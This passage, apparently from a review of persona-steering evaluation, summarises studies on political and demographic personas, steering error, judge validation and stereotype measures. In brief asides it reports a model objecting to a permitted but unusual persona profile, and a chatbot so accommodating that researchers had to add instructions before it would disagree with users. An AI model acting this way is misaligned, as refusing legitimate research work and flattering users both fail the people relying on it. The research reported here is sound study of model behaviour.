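Newer models shift their answers a long way when given a political persona. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote personas for the economic left, the economic right, social authoritarians and social libertarians, each in moderate, stronger and extreme versions. Each model answered a 70-question political quiz ten times with each persona and ten times without one. The quiz scores answers from 0 to 100 on four axes, and the study mainly uses two of them, economics and society (progress against tradition).

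The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas that span the political range. A neutral persona of similar length moved DeepSeek's model by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme personas, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the movement.

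The next table shows how far each extreme persona moved the models from the default and how far they remained from the relevant end of the scale, averaged over the models.

| Extreme persona | Distance moved | Distance left to the end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

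The models moved further when steered right than when steered left, but they got closer to the left end of the scale than to the right end. Six of the seven started on the economic left, so they had less distance to cover in that direction. Bućan and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of models being easier to steer right may only reflect where the models start.

That argument is convincing for economics but less so for authority. On the quiz's government axis, where 100 is full liberty and 0 is full authority, the models started at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 of the available 56 points (89%), and the libertarian persona moved them 29 of 44 (67%). The starting point therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. The libertarian persona may not have implied the most libertarian answer to every question.

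A stronger persona did not always produce more movement. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers with the extreme left persona than with the middle version. Neutral answers don't explain this, because they fell from 38% by default to 2% with the extreme persona. Safety training could be responsible, but so could the quiz, which counts support for moderate reforms as left-wing even though a revolutionary might sincerely reject them.

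In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that specified both an economic and a social position. All seven models came closer to the familiar left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the mixed left-traditional and right-progressive ones, by 6 to 13 points on average. The models also differed in range. The shape formed by connecting the four positions each model reached covered 23–33% of the square for Grok, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-5, but only 11–13% for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The quiz may explain some of the difficulty with mixed positions, because a single question can affect more than one axis.

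### Model size and richer descriptions

The sizes of most commercial models are secret, so studying the effect of size requires open models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion. The models answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and option order for each persona. The test scores economic views from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and has a similar scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

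Larger models separated the personas more clearly. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 by default, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. The smallest Gemma model stayed near the centre whatever persona it had. Only half of its answers went in the direction the persona called for, which is what guessing would produce, so its scores near the centre don't show moderation.

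Richer descriptions also helped only the larger models. Describing a persona's values in several sentences rather than with a short label generally pushed these models' economic answers further toward the extremes, but it made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. An evaluator who compares a small and a large model using only short labels may therefore underestimate the difference between them.

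The authoritarian-left persona was the hardest to match. On average across all models but the smallest, 74% of economic answers were left-wing, as requested, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian, about the same as guessing. The models almost never refused to answer. In one case, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" because it favoured rehabilitation and blamed crime on social causes. The test scores this answer as libertarian and therefore a failure, although a real authoritarian socialist might well agree with it.

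### Steering without human answers

That last example shows the main weakness of scoring movement alone. Without answers from real authoritarian socialists, an evaluator can't tell whether the model portrayed them badly or the questionnaire misclassified them. The evaluator also can't tell whether left-traditional views are hard for models to express or hard to detect with the questionnaire.

A second weakness is that movement scores reward exaggeration. To get the highest possible agreeableness index, a model must endorse every agreeable statement and reject every disagreeable one, which few agreeable people would do. Model A in the first section's gun example overshot its target, so it would score as the most steerable of the three.

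Movement scores are still useful for traits and positions that no pollster has asked about, and they make it easy to check whether a new version of a model has become more rigid. A modest number of human answers would make them much more informative. Suppose people who score high on an established agreeableness test average 0.80 on the benchmark's own yes/no questions. A model that moves from 0.70 to 0.85 has then gone slightly too far, and a higher index would mean a worse match.

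### Miscalibration and side effects

Conditioning can also change things that nobody asked to change. Chang and colleagues measure this in text rewriting, where software can check the result. They score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so that a text becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. A request such as "make this harder to read and slightly longer" also becomes a point, the place where the rewritten text should end up. With S for the source text, R for the request and O for the model's output, the measures are:

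steering error = distance from O to R

miscalibration = error along the line from S to R ÷ distance from S to R

side effects = error at right angles to that line ÷ distance from S to O

Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both difficulty and formality. A user asks the model to raise difficulty to 0.7 and leave formality alone, and the output scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. The model fell 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.33. Side effects are the 0.2 change in formality divided by the text's total movement, √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, which gives 0.71. A score of 0.71 means that the text moved as far in other directions as it did in the requested one.

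The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each. It gave equal weight to common and unusual combinations, because ordinary chat logs contain few requests for something like "more formal but shorter". Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random changes. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely decreased with size, and the lowest median among the Llama models tested was 0.718. OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini followed a similar pattern, but all these models are now old.

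The side-effects measure also counts some errors that most people wouldn't call side effects. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and length, and the model increases only difficulty, the score is 0.71 even though nothing unrequested changed. Each request in the main test involved three of the four attributes, so some of the high scores probably reflect uneven changes to the requested attributes. In a simpler test with two attributes and one requested change, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.147.

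However, Llama 3.3 70B did show a real side effect: when asked only to make texts harder to read, it also made them more formal. Its median error was 0.404 for requests to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests to change them in opposite directions. Mixed requests were also harder with the left-traditional personas.

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies. Better prompts mostly improved calibration. The best combination reduced Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. That combination left out the instruction to change nothing else, an instruction that had made calibration worse.

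**Best-of-N sampling** generates N outputs and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With N = 4, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 GPT-4.1 reached with a single attempt. Small models can therefore produce good rewrites but rarely do so on the first try. Each further doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires scoring each output against the target. Software can measure reading difficulty, but to score a group's opinions, an evaluator would need the human answers that the model is supposed to predict.

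Here, **reinforcement learning** trains the model further by rewarding low steering error. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on the two-attribute test.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
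| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error worked far better than choosing the best of 128 attempts, but it did not reduce side effects. In the last two rows, training on either measure alone made the other worse, so an evaluator needs both. A model can avoid side effects by returning the text unchanged, which gives a miscalibration of 1. Before training, the model did this for 13% of requests.

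Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly eliminated the difference in side effects between requests that change the two attributes in the same direction and requests that change them in opposite directions. This happened mainly because side effects on same-direction requests worsened, rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on opposite-direction requests hardly changed (0.330 before, 0.317 after).

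Conditioning can also shift a model's opinions on topics the persona does not mention. In one of the follow-up tests by Bućan and colleagues, the personas described an economic position and a view of government but did not mention tradition or progress. Even so, each model's society score varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model to the traditional side. Unlike unwanted formality, this may be accurate, because real right-wing authoritarians may well be more traditional. An evaluator needs human answers on the unmentioned topics to know how much the model's answers should move.

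### Effects on other abilities

A persona can also change how well a model performs tasks. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions had the same checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A language model played the user for three to five turns.

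All eight models complied with the constraints less often when given a persona, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Software checked compliance, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and it barely changed after adjusting for reply length. Compliance fell most for constraints on a reply's content and less for those on its outer format. Survey simulations may therefore be less affected, since they usually ask only for a letter or a set of percentages.

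Most models did give more expert replies with a persona. Scores for expert depth rose by about 18 to 20 points for the four Qwen3.5 models, 11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 8 for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth, and its rate of following constraints still fell by 17 points. A Qwen model scored the replies and might have favoured its own family, but judges from three other companies also found an overall improvement. Replies with a persona also contained somewhat more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, apparently because they were longer.

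*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite effect on instruction following. They amplified or suppressed the internal units associated with high or low levels of each of five personality traits, instead of writing a persona into the prompt. In four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instruction following improved in all ten conditions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average. Accuracy on multi-step reasoning problems fell in all ten, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion.

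High and low levels of the same trait both improved instruction following and harmed reasoning, which suggests that much of the effect came from interfering with the model and not from the personality itself. Changing randomly chosen units by the same amount would help test this. The effects on reasoning nearly disappeared in a model with 14 billion parameters, so they may not apply to current large models.

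Political personas can affect performance on tasks that have a right answer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of their subject. Left, right, authoritarian and libertarian personas reduced accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while a centrist persona reduced it by 3. With only 30 topics, the differences between the political personas mean little. Personas had only a modest effect on the same models' detection of hate speech, which depended more on the group being targeted.

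These side effects matter most when a product keeps a persona on while it does other work. An evaluator can measure them by running a few tasks with known answers under three conditions: the political persona, a neutral persona of the same length, and no persona. If accuracy falls with both personas, the longer prompt is probably the cause. If it falls only with the political persona, the viewpoint itself is affecting the model's work.

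## Scoring written statements instead of multiple-choice answers

People who give a model a persona often want it to write something, such as a speech, a reply in a debate or an interview answer. Multiple-choice results are weak evidence of how well it will do so, because Pew's options already put each view into words and the model only has to pick one. When the model writes, it has to put the view into words, stick to it and give reasons. Written text is also harder to score, because someone has to read it and decide which view it supports before it can be placed on an answer scale.

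### A test with two opposed stances

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) measures steerability by scoring statements that a model writes for a persona. Each persona combines a demographic group with a stance, such as a political liberal who wants a much larger military. The model is prompted to write statements that this person would agree with and other people would not. A second model then judges whether each statement is more likely to support the requested stance or the opposite one. The steerability score is the percentage of statements judged to support the requested stance.

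The stances came from four Pew polls in OpinionQA. The researchers chose 20 each on politics, race and gender, looking for those that most divided liberals from conservatives, Black people from white people, and women from men. They dropped any stance that fewer than 5% of a group held, so every persona describes a reasonable number of real people. A persona is congruous if Pew respondents in its group were more likely than those outside it to hold the stance, and incongruous if they were less likely. The liberal who wants a larger military is incongruous, and a conservative who wants one is congruous.

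Each stance had five prompts: one with no group, and two for each of the paired groups, one with the group first and one with the stance first. Seven models wrote 50 statements per prompt, for a total of 105,000 statements across the 60 stances. The models, all long obsolete, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and four versions of Tulu 2, a retrained Llama 2. GPT-4 judged the statements but wrote none of them, so that it would not be grading its own work.

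The test is easy in one respect, because the prompt specifies which stance to take. The model only needs to follow that instruction, without inferring what liberals think about the military.

### Did the judge agree with people?

Crowdworkers labeled 1,200 of the statements, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs with an F1 score of 96.3% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's "supports" labels that the crowdworkers agreed with and the share of the crowdworkers' "supports" labels that GPT-4 also gave.

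The F1 score is high partly because most of the statements did support the requested stance. If the judge and the crowdworkers used the "supports" label equally often, the F1 score and kappa together imply that about 80% of statements received it. A judge that always answered "supports" would then have an F1 of about 89% and a kappa of 0. Kappa is therefore more informative here, and 0.808 is still good. Under the same assumption, the judge and the crowdworkers would have disagreed on about 6% of statements.

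Agreement varied by stance, from a kappa of 0.425 for wanting a larger government to 1.0 for preferring local schools. One disputed statement said that students should be free to choose the school that suits them best. GPT-4 classified this as support for attending local schools, but annotators read it as support for leaving the local area, since most students already go to local schools. Another said that undocumented immigrants should be able to become citizens after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 classified it as support for a path to citizenship, but annotators thought the strict conditions suggested support for tougher enforcement.

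The sample probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out statements marked as ambiguous and everything from the two Tulu models that had no preference training, whose statements were sometimes less relevant. On the example form in the paper, annotators are also asked to justify an answer of "B" or "Ambiguous" but not "A", so "A" takes the least work. The annotators often disagreed, and their average pairwise kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.59 depending on the stance.

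### Personas that break with their group

The table gives the average steerability scores of the seven models.

| Topic | No group | Congruous | Incongruous | Congruous minus incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The gap averages 9.7 points. Naming a congruous group made almost no difference, so the models could write in support of these stances. They did worse when the group was incongruous with the stance. On politics, the smallest Tulu model without preference training fell from 90.0% to 63.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 83.5%, although it had almost no gap on race or gender.

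In many of the failures, the model reverted to the group's typical view. A model told to write as a liberal who wants a larger military would sometimes argue for a smaller one. Liu, Diab and Fried suggest that the models overgeneralise from the group label, giving more weight to what most liberals think than to the view specified in the prompt. The score doesn't show exactly how often this happened, because a vague statement can also fail. Evaluators should report statements that take the opposite side separately from those that take neither.

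Many real people hold incongruous views. In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 liberals and tells 40 of them to support a larger military and the other 60 to oppose it. At the average failure rates for politics, about 10 of the 40 would fail to support it, and 4 or 5 of the 60 would fail to oppose it. If every failure counts as the opposite view, measured support would be about 35% instead of 40%. The total would be off by only about 5 points, even though a quarter of the simulated dissenters failed to express their assigned view.

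Preference training improved the scores but made the statements more alike. Among the models based on Llama 2, the average score was 81.1% for those trained only on example replies, 87.8% for those trained directly on pairs of better and worse replies, and 90.3% for those trained with a reward model. The reward-model versions improved most on stances typical of liberals and women.

To measure variety, the researchers converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between statements from the same prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable model, scored 0.186, compared with 0.535 for the larger Tulu model without preference training. The two larger Tulu models offer the fairest comparison because they share a base model and a size, and between them preference training reduced variety only from 0.535 to 0.478. The steerability score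 does not measure variety, so a model that wrote the same suitable sentence 50 times would get 100%.

### Newer evidence on unusual personas

The political quiz in the previous section suggests that newer commercial models are also harder to steer toward unusual combinations of views, but it did not test written statements.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) again used Pew's respondents, this time with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that ordinary prompting tends to produce generic answers. When the models were given only a backstory, all three correctly predicted exactly 13.8% of people's answers on politics, which suggests they gave much the same answers whoever the person was. Their main comparison of congruous and incongruous personas uses word overlap with a reference answer and variety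 of wording. Neither can show whether a reply took the right side, so the comparison does not replicate the 2024 result.

Some models reject unusual profiles outright. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that objected to a profile of an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The study had kept such profiles on purpose because some accountants are neurotic and disagreeable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers needed chatbots that would sometimes disagree with a participant from their own party. They had to add instructions because the model was too accommodating. It may have been reverting to the party line or simply agreeing with the user out of habit.

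Newer models therefore still seem to have trouble with people whose views are unusual for their group, but the gap may no longer be 9.7 points. An evaluator can measure the current gap with little effort by testing the same stance with a congruous group, an incongruous group and no group.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Liu, Diab and Fried also tested whether a model's multiple-choice answers predict its steerability in text. They gave each model the original Pew questions with no persona and checked whether the side it favoured was also the side on which it scored higher when writing. The two matched 51.5% of the time, about what chance would produce. Across all models and stances, the multiple-choice answers explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

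This is good evidence that a model's default opinions don't show which views it can be steered toward. It is weaker evidence about multiple-choice tests of steerability, because the models had no persona when they answered the survey. The comparison is also noisy for a model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored close to 100% on most stances, so tiny differences determined which side scored higher.

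*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing with writing more directly. The model receives a person's earlier posts or messages, or a fictional character's profile and earlier lines, along with a new situation. In the first test, it picks the real response from four options. In the second, it writes a response, and GPT-5 judges whether that response or one of three wrong options best fits the person or character. Guessing would score 25% on the first test. The table shows the results for GPT-5-Chat.

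| Source | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese social media | 46.9% | 38.7% |
| Telegram messages | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| Characters in eight novels | 89.4% | 52.9% |
| Average | 71.2% | 48.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score fell even more, from 76.2% to 47.9%. However, the multiple-choice scores may be inflated. For the novels, a language model wrote the wrong options, while the right ones came from published books that the models had probably seen in training. A model could often find the right answer by recognising the book or spotting the machine-written text. The gap is smallest for social media, where the comparison is fairer because the wrong options were other users' real replies.

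### The right side in the wrong voice

A judge that checks only a statement's stance will accept one that reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Suppose the persona is a liberal who wants a larger military. The model could write that the country needs more troops to defend democracies from invasion, or that liberals have made the country weak. Both statements support the requested stance and earn a point, but few liberals would write the second.

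*TwinVoice* rates several of these qualities separately. Models did best on word choice and consistency of opinion, and worst on tone and recall of personal facts.

Another approach is to ask people to tell imitations from real replies, and their success depends on how well they know the target. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitations with a small open model. Judges ranked the imitations and the volunteer's real reply by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had read a basic profile, ranked one of the imitations first more often than the real reply. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real reply first most often.

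Fine-tuning on the messages helped the imitations most with the style of everyday chat, while looking up relevant old messages helped most with opinions. Combining the two worked best. The study had only one volunteer, so it can't show how well this carries over to other people, but it suggests that style and opinion need separate scores.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) added human impersonators for comparison. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator has a text chat of up to ten minutes with two players. One is supposed to be a person the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator. The three plan something together, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, which discourages questions only the real person could answer. The interrogator then says which player is real.

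The AI played one of the paper's authors. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired. Its prompt contained the author's personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, it also retrieved relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. The interrogators were the author's friends and colleagues, who did not know that an AI was taking part.

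| The two players | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The real person and a human impersonator | Real person chosen in 17 of 30 rounds | 39–73% |
| The AI and a friend, both posing as the author | AI chosen in 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| The author and the AI | Author chosen in 13 of 20 | 43–82% |

None of these results is distinguishable from guessing, so the AI could be better or worse than the author's friends at impersonating the author. If interrogators could identify the author 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than guessing. The last comparison may also have favoured the AI, because the author was answering two chats at once.

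The human baseline is still valuable. Interrogators did little better than chance when a friend was the impersonator, so a machine that fools them half the time does not necessarily imitate the person accurately. The interviews revealed more than the scores, with friends noticing that the AI overused the author's emojis and catchphrases. It also ignored an insult that the author would have answered, possibly in part because it was instructed to stay on topic.

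Evaluators could adapt this design for groups. Republicans could read statements by real Republicans, by a model, and by Democrats trying to sound Republican, then say which ones a fellow Republican wrote. If the model's statements pass less often than the Democrats', the persona is poor, no matter how often it takes the Republican side.

### Validating a model judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most large tests of written personas use a model instead. But a model that can't tell who is speaking is unlikely to be good at rating how well a character is played. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, showed models short dialogues from novels, scripts and videos and asked who was speaking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The gap would be smaller on ordinary dialogue, because the researchers kept only the cases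 in which another model gave the right answer a probability of 50% or less. Newer models may also do better.

Model judges can also favour text from their own family of models. In *TwinVoice*, GPT-5 was the judge and GPT-5-Chat was one of the models tested. GPT-5-Chat beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.6 points on the writing task but trailed it by 5 points on the multiple-choice task, which used no judge. The 0.6-point lead is too small to trust when the judge may favour a related model. Du and colleagues checked the judge against three experts and found a kappa of 0.646, close to the 0.673 between the experts themselves, but with only 50 items they could easily have missed a modest bias toward one model.

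A judge's scores may reflect its own stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* found signs that reward models, which score text much as judges do, stereotype some demographic groups. The risk is greater when the judge is asked "How much does this sound like a Republican?" than when it is asked "Which of these two stances does this support?"

Using several judges helps only partly. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same replies. For one setting meant to make a model more inventive, they gave 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8 out of 100. Such close agreement makes it unlikely that one developer's quirks explain the score, but models trained on similar text can share the same mistake. Human labels are still necessary, and an evaluator can collect and use them as follows:

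1. Sample statements at random from every model and every type of persona, including vague and irrelevant ones.
2. Remove phrases such as "As a conservative", so that the judge can't rely on the label.
3. Have at least three people label each statement without seeing the judge's answer, and let them choose "neither".
4. Add some statements designed to mislead, such as "Many people want a larger military, and they are wrong".
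5. Run the judge with the two stances in both orders, and repeat the test with a judge from a company that has no model in the comparison.
6. Report the judge's errors separately for congruous and incongruous personas, alongside the agreement between people.

The human labels can also correct the judge's scores. Suppose people read 200 statements and find that 160 support the requested stance. The judge accepts 152 of those 160 (95%) and wrongly accepts 8 of the other 40 (20%). It therefore reports 160 out of 200, or 80%, which is exactly right because its errors cancel out. They won't cancel out for a persona with a different score. The correction is:

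true share = (judge's share − wrongly accepted) / (rightly accepted − wrongly accepted)

If the judge's score for an incongruous persona is 65%, the true share is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 60%. The true gap between the two personas is therefore 20 points, compared with 15 in the judge's scores. A judge with the same error rates for every persona always shrinks such gaps, so the true gap in the 2024 study may have been larger than 9.7 points. If the judge makes more mistakes on incongruous personas, the measured gap could be too large or too small, and each type of persona needs its own correction.

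## Checking whether a group is portrayed by stereotype

A statement can take the requested side and still stereotype a group. To test for this, an evaluator first has to distinguish four things that are easy to confuse. The examples below come from Pew's gun survey, GPT-4 texts collected in *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), and *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024).

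| | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Real average difference | 76% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans put at least a fair amount of blame on easy legal access to guns | Pew |
| Stereotype: a generalisation about the group | Asked for a woman's forum comment on no particular topic, the model praises a new vacuum cleaner | Cheng and colleagues |
| Caricature: an exaggerated portrayal in which identity crowds out the subject | Asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers, the model writes about LGBTQ+ activism | Cheng and colleagues |
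| Loss of variety within a group | Nonbinary personas keep describing how people ignore their pronouns, while real nonbinary people describe more varied experiences | Wang and colleagues |

The gun figures would become a stereotype if a model treated every Republican as someone who plays down legal access.

### How a stereotype can hide behind a good match

Suppose two groups of equal size support a policy at rates of 60% and 40%, and a model gives 90% and 10%. Support across the whole population is 50% in both cases, so the model gets the total right but exaggerates the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 80.

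One way to detect this is to calculate η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between group averages / total variance

With support coded as 1 and opposition as 0, the total variance is 0.25 for both the people and the model. The variance between groups is 0.01 for the people and 0.16 for the model, so η², the between-group share of the total variance, is 4% for the people and 64% for the model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the difference the stereotyping index, which is 0.60 here.

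One study tested four models on questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. On the American questions, the percentages Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave were close to the real overall results, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.017. But the models greatly exaggerated the role of politics on some questions. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers. The share of real people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their answers, but up to 67% of the variation in one model's answers.

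Small positive values of the index mean little, because chance alone would produce an η² of about 6% with about 100 simulated respondents spread over seven political categories. The models' median index on the American questions was only 0.03 to 0.10. The results for gender roles and banks are much too large to be due to chance. Using a more capable model did not help, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

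The index also doesn't distinguish exaggerated differences between groups from lost variety within them. A model that got both group averages exactly right but gave every member of a group the same answer would have an η² of 100%.

### The caricature test

Cheng and colleagues designed a test for written text that looks for caricature directly. It has four steps:

1. Have the model write three sets of 100 texts. The tested set has both a persona and a topic, such as a nonbinary person's comment on computers. The default-persona set keeps the topic but attributes the comment to "a person". The default-topic set keeps the persona but names no topic.
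2. Train a classifier to distinguish the tested texts from the default-persona texts, and measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen. This measures individuation, or how recognisable the persona is. If the accuracy is about 50%, the classifier is guessing, so the texts can't be a caricature and the test stops.
3. Find the words that are significantly more common in the default-topic set than in the default-persona set, and the reverse. Use a language model to convert each word, in context, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtract the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words. The result is a semantic axis that runs from the topic to the persona.
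4. Calculate how closely each set of texts points along this axis, on a scale from −1 to 1, and normalise the result:

exaggeration = (tested text − default persona) / (default topic − default persona)

Suppose the similarity to the axis is −0.2 for the default persona, 0.6 for the persona with no topic and 0.4 for the tested text. The exaggeration score is then (0.4 + 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The tested text is three quarters of the way from an ordinary comment on the topic to a text about the persona's identity.

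In 2023, Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 with 14 personas that varied in race, gender, politics or age. The classifier recognised every persona more often than chance. In forum comments, the five most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. In interview answers, an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona in the top five. Men and women had the lowest scores. General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced much more caricature than specific ones, probably because a general topic gives the model little to write about except the persona.

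The test's main limitation is that it uses no human answers, as with movement scores. Hispanic people may mention their background when they write about health, so a score of 0.75 shows exaggeration only if their real comments score lower on the same axis.

A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. GPT-4's female persona scored low even though its texts contained several gender stereotypes. English speakers and language models often treat "person" as meaning a man, so the word isn't neutral. A persona that resembles the model's default person will tend to score low.

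*CoMPosT* varied only short labels. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed personas with longer instructions in simulated social networks and found that these instructions, and not just the demographic labels, were the main cause of polarisation. An evaluator should therefore test the full prompt that a simulation will use.

### Comparing the simulated gap with the human gap

When human answers are available, a simpler test is to compare the gap between two simulated groups with the gap between the real ones, using the same units for both:

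gap = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation within the human groups

Suppose real members of two groups average 3.5 and 2.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.25 within each group. The real gap is 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8 standard deviations. If the simulated groups average 4.0 and 2.0, the simulated gap is 2.0 / 1.25 = 1.6, twice the real one. Each simulated average is only half a point from the real average, so the alignment score from the section on matching groups could still be as high as 0.875 for both groups.

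Both gaps must be measured in human standard deviations. If the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 0.625, dividing by that instead would give a gap of 3.2, and the model would seem to have quadrupled the difference. Reporting the difference between the gaps as well as their ratio is useful, because the ratio is unstable when the human gap is small. With 100 people in each group, the human gap has a typical sampling error of 0.14 standard deviations, so the true gap might be zero even if the measured gap is 0.1.

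For each answer scale, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of people at the upper end. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median simulated gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. These ratios are probably somewhat too high, because the most extreme of several small simulated groups is usually extreme partly by chance. However, some simulated gaps were almost entirely absent among real people. On whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

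Models seem better at predicting which questions will divide two groups than at predicting the size of the divide. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area. Each prompt contained a resident's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. The researchers registered predictions for 22 questions before the survey took place, so the model could not have seen the results.

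Ranking the questions by predicted gap and by real gap gave similar orders for city and county residents (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect) and for Black and White residents (0.68). When Bafna and colleagues ignored the direction of the gaps and ranked only their sizes, the correlations fell to 0.48 and −0.05. For conservatives and liberals, the predicted and real rankings were almost unrelated (0.08), but this is weak evidence against the model. Those groups differed so little on local matters that even the gaps measured in two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of only 0.35.

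Bafna and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of its own sample. This is fine for ranking gaps but makes their sizes hard to compare between the simulation and people. The average variance was 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 among people, so the same gap in scale points would look about 1.3 times as large in the simulation.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that in large replication studies, simulated effects correlated moderately to strongly with human effects but were larger on average.

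### Changing one field of a profile

In a one-field swap, the evaluator changes one detail of a persona, such as from manager to non-manager, and asks the same questions again. Any systematic change in the answers must come from that detail.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (August 2026) used this method in *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit based on psychometrics, the science of measuring traits and attitudes. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change in spring 2020. They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the profiles of 100 of these employees. The table shows the average shift across 12 scales, in human standard deviations.

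| Field swapped | Average shift in the models | Range across models | Average human difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (manager or not) | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 |
| Education (university or secondary) | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | None detected |

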